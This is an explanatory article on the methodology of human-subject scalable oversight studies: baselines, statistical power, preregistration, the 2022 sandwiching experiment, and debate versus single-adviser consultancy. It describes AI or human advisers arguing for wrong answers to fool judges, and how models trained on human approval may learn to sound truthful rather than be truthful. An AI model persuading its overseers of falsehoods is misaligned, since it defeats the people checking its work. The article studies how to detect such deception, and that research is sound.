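# Baselines, statistical power and preregistration in human-subject studies of AI oversight

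## What a human-subject oversight study tests

In a human-subject oversight study, people check the work of an AI system. These people, called judges, decide which answer to a question is right, and the experimenter, who knows the correct answer, counts how often they succeed. Some judges work alone, while others follow a protocol, a procedure that gives them information or help, such as a debate between two AI advisers or a conversation with the system they are checking. The study tests whether the protocol lets people judge a system that knows more about the subject than they do.

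Such experiments belong to the field of scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines this as the problem of supervising systems that may surpass people at most of the skills a task requires. The problem arises in practice because developers train AI models partly on human judgments. People say which of a model's answers they prefer, and training makes the preferred kind more frequent. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Such judges can easily reward code that only looks right.

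Checking an answer is often easier than producing it, and where it is, people may need no special protocol. For example, someone who could never have found a mathematical proof can still have a computer verify it. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call tasks with clear criteria for success "crisp" and tasks where reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good "fuzzy". Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. Oversight is harder when people make systematic errors in judging a fuzzy task, such as deciding what a set of correlated experiments implies about the safety of the next AI system. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval makes this problem worse, because the errors that remain are the ones reviewers tend to miss.

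Researchers have proposed debate and similar protocols for this situation, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using one in production. Evidence on whether they work therefore has to come mainly from experiments.

### Questions with a hidden answer key

An experimenter must know the right answers to score judges, although the situation of interest is one where nobody knows them. Experimenters usually handle this by holding the answer key and picking judges who could not have written it. Bowkis and colleagues describe two ways to do this. Researchers can give non-experts a task that an expert in the field can easily check, so that the expert supplies the key. They can also use research problems whose solutions appeared after the model's training data ends, so that the researchers have the answer but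 the model has not seen it.

Experimenters can also keep judges ignorant by limiting their time. Bowman and colleagues gave people five minutes to answer questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read. They used the existing labels of multiple-choice tests in place of experts. This simplifies sandwiching, a design in which the model is more capable than the judges but less capable than specialists.

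These substitutes limit what a study can show. A multiple-choice test has an answer key because its questions have settled answers, which the worrying tasks lack. The models also usually stay fixed during the study. Bowman and colleagues did not retrain their assistant during the experiment, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used AI debaters without further training. A good result in such a setting is evidence that a protocol helps people with the errors a model happens to make, but it is weaker evidence about errors that survived training because judges overlooked them.

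### The parts of a study

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested simple oversight protocols on hard questions with two possible answers. Judges working alone were right 55% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. The model they oversaw was right 75% of the time when asked the questions directly. Judges who talked to the model before deciding were right 71% of the time.

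The study has judges, items (the questions) and an overseen model. The protocol is the judges' conversation with the model. The comparison arm, meaning the group or condition without the protocol, is the same judges before that conversation. The outcome is the share of correct decisions.

Studies differ in their raters, items and protocols, and these choices affect the results. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) recruited 416 raters through Prolific, an online service that supplies paid participants. The 3,957 items included factual questions, plans by AI agents that might be unsafe, and transcripts in which a model might be lying. The study compared two forms of AI assistance with an unaided arm. In one assisted arm, raters saw up to three candidate answers from the model in random order, each with a short rationale. In the other, the model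 split the task into subtasks, answered those where its confidence was high, and left the rest to the rater. Three people rated each item in each arm, for a total of 35,613 judgments, and the most common of the three answers counted as the group's decision.

For their oversight study, Shi and colleagues wanted reference answers that were at least 90% accurate. They also wanted tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, because judges have little to correct when a model is almost perfect. They considered more than forty benchmarks, and near-perfect model scores were a common reason for dropping one. Their main model, Anthropic's Sonnet, scored 65.3% on the final set, but that score is partly a result of the selection and does not measure how reliable the model is in general.

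Experimenters can make comparisons by assigning different people to different conditions or by questioning the same people twice. Carro and colleagues did both. Every judge answered before and after the AI advisers argued, and a separate group heard from a single adviser instead of reading a debate. The separate group matters because people may change their answers merely from thinking about a question again, and experimenters cannot separate that from the effect of the protocol using a before-and-after difference alone.

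Accuracy is the main outcome in nearly all of these studies, but many experimenters also ask judges how confident they are. Confidence is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the judgments made with 80% confidence are correct. Judges who are right 71% of the time but report 85% confidence on average are overconfident by 14 percentage points. The Brier score is a common summary measure. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 or 0). Lower is better, and a judge who says 50% every time scores 0.25. The score reflects both accuracy and calibration, so it does not isolate either.

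Judges' confidence can help predict whether they are correct even if it isn't calibrated. Carro and colleagues found that among judges who had read a debate, 61.3% of all judgments were correct, compared with 75.0% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 on a scale from 0 to 100. If the scale is read as a probability, the judges were overconfident, because at least 85% of these high-confidence judgments should have been correct.

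How much any of these outcomes should change a reader's mind depends on what the result is compared with, how many people and items were tested, and whether the researchers chose their analysis before seeing the data.

### Compared with what

Judges score 71% after a conversation with the model, which is 16 points above the 55% they reach alone but 4 points below the 75% scored by the model's answers, which they were checking. The conversation therefore looks helpful or harmful depending on which baseline is used.

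Both statements are correct, but they bear on different choices. The gain of 16 points matters when deciding whether to give the model to people who have to answer such questions anyway, while the loss of 4 points matters when deciding whether to have judges check the model's answers before they are used. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) reports the same pattern. Workers were right 61.2% of the time alone and 82.4% with help from one of two AI models, but GPT-4o, the stronger of the two, scored 88.4% by itself and 85.1% in a team with a worker.

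A null baseline is the score that a simple rule reaches without any skill in evaluating the model's arguments. In the example, always accepting the model's answer (deference) scores 75%, and tossing a coin scores 50%. Researchers can build null baselines that are harder to beat from the majority answer of several judges, or from the answer a model gives most often when asked many times.

Blind acceptance is arguably a strange standard for oversight, because a person who accepts everything never catches an error, and comparing accuracy alone can hide how many errors judges catch. A judge's accuracy equals the model's accuracy, plus the share of items on which the judge is right and the model wrong, minus the share on which the judge is wrong and the model right. In the example, judges must therefore wrongly reject 4 more answers per 100 items than they correct. They might correct none and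 wrongly reject 4, or correct 10 and wrongly reject 14. Their accuracy is 71% in both cases, but a developer who fears the model's errors much more than needless rejections could reasonably prefer the second group of judges to deference.

Shi and colleagues measured these components directly. Unaided raters were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%, so the raters' overall accuracy was 62.5%, compared with Sonnet's 65.3%. Assistance barely changed overall accuracy, which was 61.7% with the candidate answers and 64.5% with the subtasks. On items the model got wrong, however, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with the candidate answers and from 36.2% to 21.8% with the subtasks, for which the model was Google's Gemini. Raters with the subtasks therefore scored higher overall than unaided raters but caught fewer of the model's errors. Shi and colleagues describe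 these as observational comparisons between conditions, so the assistance may not account for the whole difference. Still, such a large drop with so little change in overall accuracy is a good reason to report accuracy separately for items the model got right and items it got wrong.

### On how many people and items

The 71% comes from a sample, and another sample of judges and questions would have given a somewhat different number. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, and the 95% interval here runs from 68% to 74%. If researchers repeated a valid procedure many times, about 95% of the intervals it produced would contain the true value. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) warns against the natural reading that this particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it. The paper also stresses that every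 interval rests on assumptions about how the researchers collected and analysed the data. Under those assumptions, an accuracy of either 55% or 75% for assisted judges fits the data poorly.

A false positive is a finding of a difference where none exists. If assisted judges were exactly as accurate as the model, at 75%, a test at the usual 5% significance level would still find a difference in about 5 of every 100 repetitions of the study. Researchers report such tests with a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the tested hypothesis and every other assumption were true. For 71% against 75%, the p-value was .007. This is not the probability that judges and model are equally good, though people with statistical training often read it that way. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy,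 Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misreadings of this kind in every group, including statisticians and teachers of methods.

Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. If the true accuracy of assisted judges is 71% and a team tests it against a fixed 75%, the power to detect the 4-point shortfall is about 16% with 100 independent judgments and about 82% with 1,000. Assisted judges' 16-point advantage over unaided judges is much easier to detect. A study with two separate groups of 100 judgments each would detect it about 65% of the time.

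A small study can therefore easily find that a protocol beats unaided judgment but shows "no significant difference" from the model, even when the protocol actually does worse than the model, because the sample is too small to detect the gap. In such cases, Greenland and colleagues advise checking whether the confidence interval includes differences large enough to matter.

These calculations depend heavily on the judgments being independent. A thousand judgments can come from a thousand people who answer one question each, or from ten people who answer the same hundred questions. In the second case, one gifted judge or a batch of unusually easy questions can shift the result, so the study provides less information than a thousand independent judgments would.

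### Decided when

If the comparison in the example had been chosen only after seeing the data, the paper could have reported the 16-point gain as a success and left out the model's own score, and every number in it would still have been accurate.

Preregistration guards against this. Before they see the data, researchers file a dated public record of their hypotheses, sample size, rules for excluding participants and planned analyses. In the example, the team might state that the main test compares assisted judges with the model's 75%, and that it will exclude anyone who fails the comprehension questions. An analysis that follows such a plan is confirmatory because it tests a hypothesis fixed in advance. An exploratory analysis looks for patterns in data already collected. If the team noticed afterwards that the conversations seemed to help with medical questions but not with legal ones,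 that would be an exploratory finding and a reason to run another study.

The 5% false positive rate applies to a single test chosen beforehand. A team that searches ten unrelated subgroups in which the protocol makes no difference has a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect. This can happen without bad faith, since each choice of subgroup or exclusion rule can look sensible when someone makes it. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) cites a large 2015 project that repeated published studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported significant results, compared with 36% of the repetitions, which found effects about half as large. Low power and selective publication also contributed to this gap, so preregistration alone would not have closed it.

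A single paper can include both preregistered and exploratory analyses. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports an experiment with 327 participants on how people learn from an AI system's probability estimates. Under a preregistered rule, the researchers excluded 27 participants who failed an attention check, leaving 300. They also preregistered four of their analyses and marked a fifth, unregistered one, on how informative people's judgments were, as exploratory.

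Preregistering a comparison does not make it a good one. Researchers could preregister a study that compares an oversight protocol only with unaided judges, follow the plan exactly, and report a 16-point benefit even though people using the protocol are less accurate than the model they oversee.

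## Ten workers and an unreliable chatbot in 2022

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, ran an influential early test of an oversight protocol. People who chatted with an AI assistant answered hard questions more accurately than either the people or the assistant did alone, a comparison that the conversations in the previous example failed. The study had only ten paid workers, two of whom the researchers excluded. A later reanalysis raised the possibility that many of the gains came from workers answering the questions they already knew the answers to and accepting the assistant's answers on the rest.

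### Sandwiching

The design comes from *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) by Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy. Cotra observed that GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, was trained on a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies, so it could plausibly have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit. Instead, it tended to imitate a random internet user. Cotra wanted researchers to practise drawing out such knowledge from existing models before models become more capable than nearly everyone at nearly everything.

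In Cotra's sandwiching proposal, people less capable than the model have to get it to perform as well as it would if people more capable than the model supervised it. For example, people who cannot program might try to get a coding model to perform as well as one trained by expert software engineers, or people who speak only English might oversee translations into French. Cotra expected them to need help, such as models that explain technical terms or a way to split a problem among many people.

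The more capable group, the experts, sets the standard for success. In a reply to a comment on the post, Cotra agreed that they should have no other role and that none of their data should be used in training. If they helped in any other way, the experiment would no longer resemble a future in which no such experts exist.

### The experiment

Bowman and colleagues chose two sets of multiple-choice questions, each with four options, so guessing scores 25%. MMLU draws largely on practice tests for school, university and professional exams. One question is whether a rule about minimum lot sizes in a deed is an easement or a negative covenant. Many of the questions need specialised knowledge that most people lack. A language model has much of this knowledge but may combine it badly. The other set, QuALITY, tests reading comprehension, and the five-minute limit on a long story made the workers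 less capable than they would have been with more time.

The data-labelling company Surge AI supplied five workers for each task and paid them at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for correct answers. Each worker answered 100 questions with the assistant and a different 100 without it. The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful in conversation. Workers could ask it anything and could reset the conversation at any time, which helped because the model tended not to contradict its earlier statements. On QuALITY, the model had access to the full story. The instructions for that task warned that workers who simply asked the model for answers would get fewer than three quarters right.

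These are the shares of correct answers, with four workers counted for each task:

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Workers alone, average | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Workers alone, weighted vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best of 20 chains of reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Workers with the model, average | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Workers with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
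| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The weighted vote combines the four workers' answers and gives confident answers more influence. For the best-of-20 score, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times, and a second model, trained to predict human preferences, picked one version. On MMLU, the researchers also showed the model five solved examples.

Assisted workers beat the model's best score by about 10 percentage points on both tasks. They beat their unaided average by 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY. The largest gain the paper reports, 36 points, is the difference between the two weighted votes on QuALITY.

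The study's design makes the exact size of these gains uncertain. The assisted and unaided scores come from different samples of 100 questions, and the model's scores come from the full question sets, so differences in difficulty may account for part of each gap. Bowman and colleagues note that practice would have favoured the unaided round, because it came last, and so would have hidden some of the assistant's benefit. Fatigue would have lowered the unaided scores and made the benefit look larger.

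The workers also saw the correct answer after each question, which departs from Cotra's rule about experts. The researchers wanted workers to learn which ways of questioning the model worked. They doubted that the feedback taught any reusable facts, since the questions were so varied, and accuracy in the assisted round rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves. But feedback can also teach people when to trust a model. The MMLU workers learned to believe the assistant's statements of fact and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Someone overseeing a model on questions without an answer key would have to learn this without such feedback.

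The workers' notes describe how they tried to check the assistant. On MMLU, some asked for definitions and facts before mentioning the question, so that a wrong answer would not sway them. Others turned each option into a separate true-or-false question and reset the conversation between questions to expose inconsistencies. On QuALITY, workers asked for quotations and checked whether the quotations appeared in the story.

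Such cross-examination could fail. One question was about which leadership style produced the most work in a well-known 1939 experiment. The worker asked about the authoritarian style in a fresh conversation, and the model replied, with a plausible explanation, that it was not the most productive. The worker chose the democratic style, but the correct answer was the authoritarian one. Even when the assisted workers' weighted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY.

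### The two workers left out

In each task, one of the five workers did far better alone than the other four, scoring 84% against 57% on MMLU and 89% against 49% on QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues removed both workers from all results because sandwiching requires people who lack something the model can provide, and these two had outscored the model's best result without help. The researchers could not fully rule out cheating, but from their other dealings with the two, they believed one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

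The paper mentions no exclusion rule set in advance. The exclusions were based on scores from the unaided round, which came last, so the researchers could have seen every result before deciding whom to drop. Nothing suggests that they chose with the outcome in mind, and they disclosed the exclusions, the scores and the selection effect. They also acknowledged that removing such people makes it harder to notice cases where the assistant does not help at all.

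Part of the effect is easy to calculate. With all five workers included, the unaided average rises from 57.2% to 62.6% on MMLU and from 48.6% to 56.7% on QuALITY. The paper gives no assisted scores for the two excluded workers, so the other half of the comparison requires an assumption:

| Assumption about the excluded worker | Gain on MMLU | Gain on QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as published | 18.2 points | 28.2 points |
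| Scored the same with the model as without | 14.6 points | 22.6 points |
| Fell to the model's direct score | 9.2 points | 16.6 points |

The last row shows a pessimistic case in which a talented worker accepts everything the model says. Even then, the five workers would average 71.8% on MMLU and 73.3% on QuALITY, above the model's best scores. The exclusions probably made the gain look larger, but they don't fully account for it.

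Excluding the two workers did, however, remove an awkward comparison. Working alone, they scored higher than the weighted vote of four assisted workers, with 84% against 78% on MMLU and 89% against 86% on QuALITY. The samples of questions differ, so the 3-point gap on QuALITY means little. Still, someone who needed accurate answers to these questions in 2022 might have done at least as well by finding one better judge as by giving four ordinary ones an assistant. That would not work once a model knows more than anyone available, which is the situation sandwiching is meant to imitate. Excluding the two is therefore reasonable for studying that situation, though a screening test before the experiment would have been cleaner.

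### Longer conversations and wrong answers

Bowman and colleagues suggested that cross-examination and similar strategies contributed to the workers' success. Recchia and colleagues checked this against the transcripts. Bowman's team had given them these, along with data from an unpublished replication that used a stronger model. If questioning the assistant helped workers find the truth, one might expect longer conversations to end in correct answers more often.

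On MMLU, by contrast, workers took more turns (messages to the model) on questions they got wrong. In the original data, they averaged 4.5 turns on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. In the replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Recchia and colleagues calculated that each further turn multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.93 in the original data and by 0.85 in the replication. At those rates, five more turns would correspond to a drop from a 75% chance of being right to about 68% in the original data and 57% in the replication. Workers who reset the conversation at least once were also right less often in both datasets. In the original data, accuracy was highest when workers sent the model no messages at all.

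The original experiment alone provides modest evidence. Its p-values are between .01 and .05, and the tests treat 399 answers as independent although they come from four workers and 100 questions. The replication found a stronger relation, which makes chance a much less likely explanation.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that workers may have relied on their own knowledge where they had it and accepted the model's answer elsewhere. This strategy, selective deference, would produce the observed pattern because workers would answer familiar questions quickly and correctly and use the model's answers, which were often wrong, for the rest. A worker with the model can therefore do better than either alone, even if the worker can't tell a good argument from a bad one.

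Longer conversations would also go with wrong answers if workers were good at questioning the model, because hard questions lead to longer conversations and people get them wrong more often, however long they talk. Suppose workers spend two turns on easy questions and get 90% right, and spend eight turns on hard ones and get 60% right, but would have got only 50% of the hard ones right after two turns. Wrong answers would then be more common in long conversations, even though the extra turns raised accuracy on the hard questions from 50% to 60%.

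The number of turns also does not show whether a worker accepted the model's answer. The conversations without messages are good evidence that workers sometimes relied on their own knowledge, which is half of selective deference. The evidence for the other half is weaker. Asking for an answer and accepting it takes one turn, and MMLU workers typically took several, with an average of two resets per question. They may have questioned the model at length and then deferred anyway, or they may have caught some of its mistakes. To find out, researchers would need to record what each worker believed before the conversation and measure how often workers rejected the model's wrong answers on questions they could not answer themselves. Randomly assigning turn limits would also help, because hard questions would then be equally common in short and long conversations.

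On QuALITY, Recchia and colleagues found no significant relation between the number of turns and whether the answer was correct. Correct and incorrect answers both followed an average of about 4.5 turns in the original data, and 4.4 and 4.6 turns in the replication. They point out that selective deference would have helped little there, because workers who had not read the story had little knowledge to rely on. Workers could, however, look up the model's quotations in the text. The QuALITY result is therefore better evidence that people can check a model's claims, although the time limit may have hidden a relation by cutting off long conversations about hard questions.

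### What selective deference would score

A simple calculation shows how much of the gain selective deference could explain. Suppose a judge knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and gets all of those right. On the remaining share, 1 − *k*, the judge accepts the model's answer, which is right with probability *p*. The expected accuracy is

*k* + (1 − *k*)*p*.

The unaided scores give a rough estimate of *k*. A worker who knows a share *k* and guesses among four options on the rest will score *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. Solving for *k* gives (unaided score − 0.25)/0.75, which is 43% for MMLU and 31% for QuALITY. If the model is equally accurate on the questions that workers know and on those they do not, its overall score can stand in for *p*:

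| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated share known, *k* | 43% | 31% |
| Predicted, using the model's direct score | 75.6% | 72.0% |
| Predicted, using its best-of-20 score | 80.4% | 77.3% |
| Observed average of assisted workers | 75.4% | 76.8% |

On MMLU, the prediction from the model's direct answers is almost exactly the observed score. On QuALITY it is about 5 points too low, which is consistent with workers doing more than deferring to the model. But with 100 questions, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

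The close match on MMLU is less impressive than it looks, because the model was probably more accurate on the questions that workers knew. Many facts are familiar to people because they appear in many texts, and a language model learns from the same texts. Such overlap lowers the prediction. Let *m* be the model's overall accuracy and *q* its accuracy on the questions the judge knows. Then *m* = *kq* + (1 − *k*)*p*, and substituting this into the formula gives a team score of

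*m* + *k*(1 − *q*).

A judge who selectively defers to the model improves on it only where the judge knows the answer and the model is wrong. Without overlap, *q* equals *m* and the MMLU prediction is 75.6%, as before. If the model is right on 80% of the questions that workers know, the prediction falls to 65.8%. If it is right on all of them, the prediction is 57.2%, the model's own score.

With a realistic amount of overlap, workers probably could not have reached 75.4% just by accepting the model's direct answers. They may have made up the difference by catching errors or by getting better answers out of the model. The second explanation is plausible because better prompting and automatic selection, without a human judge, raised the model's MMLU score from 57.2% to its best-of-20 score of 65.6%. If conversation had the same effect, the predicted score under selective deference with *q*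 at 80% would be 74.2%, close to the observed score. The published averages are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

The estimate of *k* is also uncertain. People often know enough to rule out some options without knowing the answer. Someone who could eliminate two of the four options on every question would score 50%, and the correction for guessing would imply that they knew a third of the answers when they knew none. People can also be confidently wrong and keep their own answer when they should defer. If this happened on 10% of MMLU questions, the prediction without overlap would drop from 75.6% to 71.3%, even after adjusting *k* to fit the unaided score.

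To defer selectively, people must also recognise what they know. The MMLU workers seem to have been fairly good at this. Without the assistant, they reported an average confidence of 54% and were right 57% of the time. Across confidence levels, the average gap between their confidence and their accuracy was 6 points. QuALITY workers were less well calibrated, reporting an average confidence of 38% but answering 49% of questions correctly.

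Selective deference is a sensible way to use an unreliable assistant and corrects some of its errors, but it helps less as models improve. If a judge knows 43% of the answers, and a model scores 95% overall and 98% on the questions the judge knows, the judge's corrections add less than 1 percentage point. A study that finds a large gain with a weak model may therefore be poor evidence of how well people could oversee a strong one.

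Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing questions that judges cannot answer themselves. Recchia and colleagues did so in their experiments, where people working alone barely beat guessing. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) also called for a harder test than QuALITY and pointed to GPQA, a set of biology, chemistry and physics questions written by specialists. Its makers checked that the questions were difficult for people from other scientific fields, even with tens of minutes and access to Google. When *k* is close to zero, selective deference amounts to accepting every answer, so judges can beat the model only by catching its errors or by getting better answers out of it.

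## Debate compared with a single AI adviser

In a debate, two AI advisers argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge picks one. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the procedure in 2018 as a way to train AI systems. They reasoned that if lying is harder than refuting a lie, a system trained to win debates will learn to tell the truth.

Studies have reached different conclusions about whether debate helps human judges, partly because they compared it with different things. Judges who read arguments for both answers did no better than judges who saw the same quotations without the arguments. In later experiments, judges of debates did about 10 percentage points better than judges who heard from a single adviser, but that adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

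### The same quotations without the arguments

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) took questions from QuALITY, the reading test that Bowman and colleagues also used, and kept one right and one wrong answer for each. Fourteen freelance writers who knew the stories stood in for AI advisers. Each defended an assigned answer in up to 500 characters and attached one to three quotations. The judges were 194 crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, who had 90 seconds with the story, far too little time to read it.

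Judges were least accurate when they had only the story and most accurate when they also had the quotations. Adding the arguments to the quotations did not help. In a follow-up survey, a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments.

The writers had worked independently, so neither side pointed out the other's mistakes. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) reports a second experiment, for which the team hired writers to rebut the existing arguments. It also replaced the crowdworkers with 16 judges, the better half of a group of 32 in a pilot. They had up to five minutes per judgment and could abstain. With the story and quotations alone, they chose the right answer on 74.8% of questions and the wrong one on 17.5%. With arguments and rebuttals as well, they were right on 72.2% and wrong on 20.7%. When the scoring encouraged them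 to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, the gap between the two conditions almost vanished. None of these differences was statistically significant. With 16 judges, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit, but it showed no sign of a large one.

This comparison is demanding because the quotations are part of what a debate produces. The writers searched the story for them in order to win. The experiments therefore tested whether the advisers' reasoning adds anything to the evidence they select, not whether debate helps a judge who would otherwise not have that evidence.

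### An adviser with an assigned answer

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges answered questions about science fiction stories they could not read. They saw only the passages that the advisers chose to quote. General knowledge was little help, and in 91% of debates the judge began with a probability between 45% and 55% for each answer. Judges therefore had little opportunity for the selective deference that complicates the 2022 chatbot results.

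The team also introduced a new comparison arm, assigned consultancy. Each question has one right and one wrong answer, and the experimenter randomly assigns one of the two to a single adviser. The adviser, who can read the story, argues for that answer whether or not it is right. The judge asks questions, reads the replies, decides when to stop, and then gives a probability for each answer. The verdict counts as correct if the right answer gets more than half. The adviser may write twice as much per turn as a debater, so that both arms allow the same amount of text per round.

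The advisers in the main experiment were again people. Nineteen people at New York University (NYU), twelve of them from its student debating team, served as both advisers and judges. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = .04). The 95% confidence interval for debate's advantage, calculated from those figures, is about 0 to 21 percentage points.

That interval treats every session as independent, although the same people judged repeatedly and some questions came up more than once. The two arms also started at different times. The researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 and devised the consultancy arm in June, and the group of participants changed in the meantime. They disclose this and support the result with partial controls, but random assignment within a single period would have provided better evidence.

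Dishonest advisers fooled the judge 40% of the time. If honest and dishonest sessions were equally common, judges must have been right about 88% of the time when the adviser was honest. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get a key piece of evidence out of a dishonest adviser, which an opponent can supply in a debate.

Debate's advantage disappeared when GPT-4 was the adviser, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. Khan, Hughes and colleagues therefore made their AI advisers more convincing in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model standing in for the judge picked the most persuasive.

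Khan and colleagues tested these advisers on 21 pre-screened people, giving each judge 47 questions. Judges read a finished transcript in the static arms and could question the advisers in the interactive arms. Accuracy was 88% with debate, 78% with assigned consultancy, and 60% for judges who saw only the question and the two answers. Debate's advantage was significant in both the static (p = .001) and interactive (p = .048) comparisons. Being able to question the debaters made no difference to accuracy.

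This is stronger evidence than the GPT-4 arms of the earlier study provide. The judges also received no feedback during the test, so they could not have learned the advisers' habits that way. But the 953 test judgments all concern a small set of questions about science fiction stories, so they provide less evidence than 953 independent judgments would.

### Letting the adviser choose

An assigned adviser defends the wrong answer on half the questions, so a judge who always agrees with it scores 50%, however capable the adviser is. Frequent agreement also limits accuracy. Suppose a judge agrees with the adviser on a share *g* of questions, where *g* is at least one half. At best, the judge accepts all the right advice, which covers half the questions, and accepts wrong advice on a further share of *g* − 0.5. Accuracy therefore cannot exceed 1.5 − *g*.

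This limit matters for the AI judges that Khan and colleagues also tested, which scored 76% with debate and 54% with consultancy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, point out that the model judge agreed with the strongest advisers more than 90% of the time. A judge that agrees this often cannot score above 60% in assigned consultancy. The same tendency reduces accuracy less in a debate, because the judge cannot agree with both sides.

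The comparison changes if the adviser picks the answer it will defend. Take 100 questions and an adviser that gets 75 of them right when it answers for itself. Suppose that judges of a debate on the same questions are right 70% of the time:

| | Experimenter assigns the answer | Adviser chooses the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the adviser defends the right answer | 50 | 75 |
| Accuracy of a judge who always agrees | 50% | 75% |
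| Debate's advantage over that judge | +20 points | −5 points |

The adviser's knowledge and the judge's credulity are the same in both columns. A researcher who ran only the assigned version would report a large benefit from debate, even though a user would have got more right answers by asking the adviser and believing it.

Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, gave the arrangement in the right-hand column its name and argued that debate researchers should use it as their baseline. The conversations in Bowman and colleagues' study were already close to this arrangement, since nobody told the assistant which answer to defend.

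One good reason to assign the answer anyway is that it produces more cases of wrong advice. In a study with 200 questions, an assigned adviser gives right and wrong advice on 100 questions each, so the study has equal power to examine how judges handle both. An adviser that chooses its own answers and is right 90% of the time gives wrong advice on only 20. If judges reject 60% of the wrong answers, the 95% interval around that figure is about ±10 points with 100 cases and about ±21 points with 20. Oversight depends most on judges' ability to reject bad advice, and open consultancy can leave very little data on it.

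Michael and colleagues had a further reason for comparing debate with an adviser told to persuade, even of a falsehood. If people cannot tell true answers from false ones, training a model on human approval may produce one that only sounds truthful, and such an adviser is a deliberate worst case of that. In a reply to Roger's post, one of the debate researchers added that differences between protocols are harder to see when judges can fall back on an answer they know to be 90% reliable. The researcher did not intend assigned consultancy as a practical way to answer questions.

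Roger accepted assigned consultancy as a "debugging baseline" for people trying to make debate work, but thinks debate should be compared with the best available alternative when the practical problem is getting good answers from an untrusted expert. The distinction is fair, so a win over assigned consultancy supports only the narrower claim that an opponent helps when an adviser may be lying.

Roger's version of open consultancy also requires the developer to train the adviser to be as convincing as possible, with a reward that depends on how likely the judge thinks the chosen answer is. If true answers are easier to argue for, an adviser that seeks this reward will defend them, even if it would otherwise deceive. After training, the developer takes the adviser's choice as the final answer.

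In principle, a single adviser could beat debate. Suppose arguments for true answers are only slightly more convincing on average, and the judge's reactions vary widely from one question to the next. A debate settles each question with one noisy comparison, so its verdict is only slightly more accurate than chance. A single adviser that cannot predict this variation does best by always defending the true answer.

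Akbir Khan, the first author of the study with persuasive debaters, objected that an argument's persuasiveness depends on the protocol. A judge shown only one argument might accept that √3 is rational or that it is irrational, and see the difference only when comparing the two arguments. If the false answer is easier to defend in isolation, an adviser trained to convince will always choose it, whereas an adviser assigned an answer would defend it half the time. Roger conceded that debate would probably work better with very capable AI systems, but considered when this starts to matter an empirical question.

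Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested both kinds of consultancy at Google DeepMind, using language models as judges and nine tasks of 128 questions each. Debate beat assigned consultancy on every task, but they call assigned consultancy a weak baseline because the adviser has an even chance of defending the wrong answer. Judge models did better with debate than when answering alone on tasks where only the advisers could see a source text. On the other tasks, debate gave a small advantage or none.

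When the adviser chose its own answer, judges were as convinced by its wrong choices as by its right ones. A developer who rewarded the adviser for convincing such a judge would reinforce its errors along with its correct answers. Kenton and colleagues also tried open debate, in which one adviser defends the answer it chooses and an opponent argues for the other. Judges then accepted somewhat fewer of the right choices and rejected many more of the wrong ones.

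Whether that exchange improves accuracy depends on how often the adviser is right. Suppose judges accept 90% of both right and wrong answers in open consultancy, but 85% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones in open debate. If the adviser is right on 75% of questions, judges score 70% with consultancy and about 74% with debate. If it is right on 90%, they score 82% with consultancy and 80.5% with debate. In both cases, they would score higher by accepting every answer.

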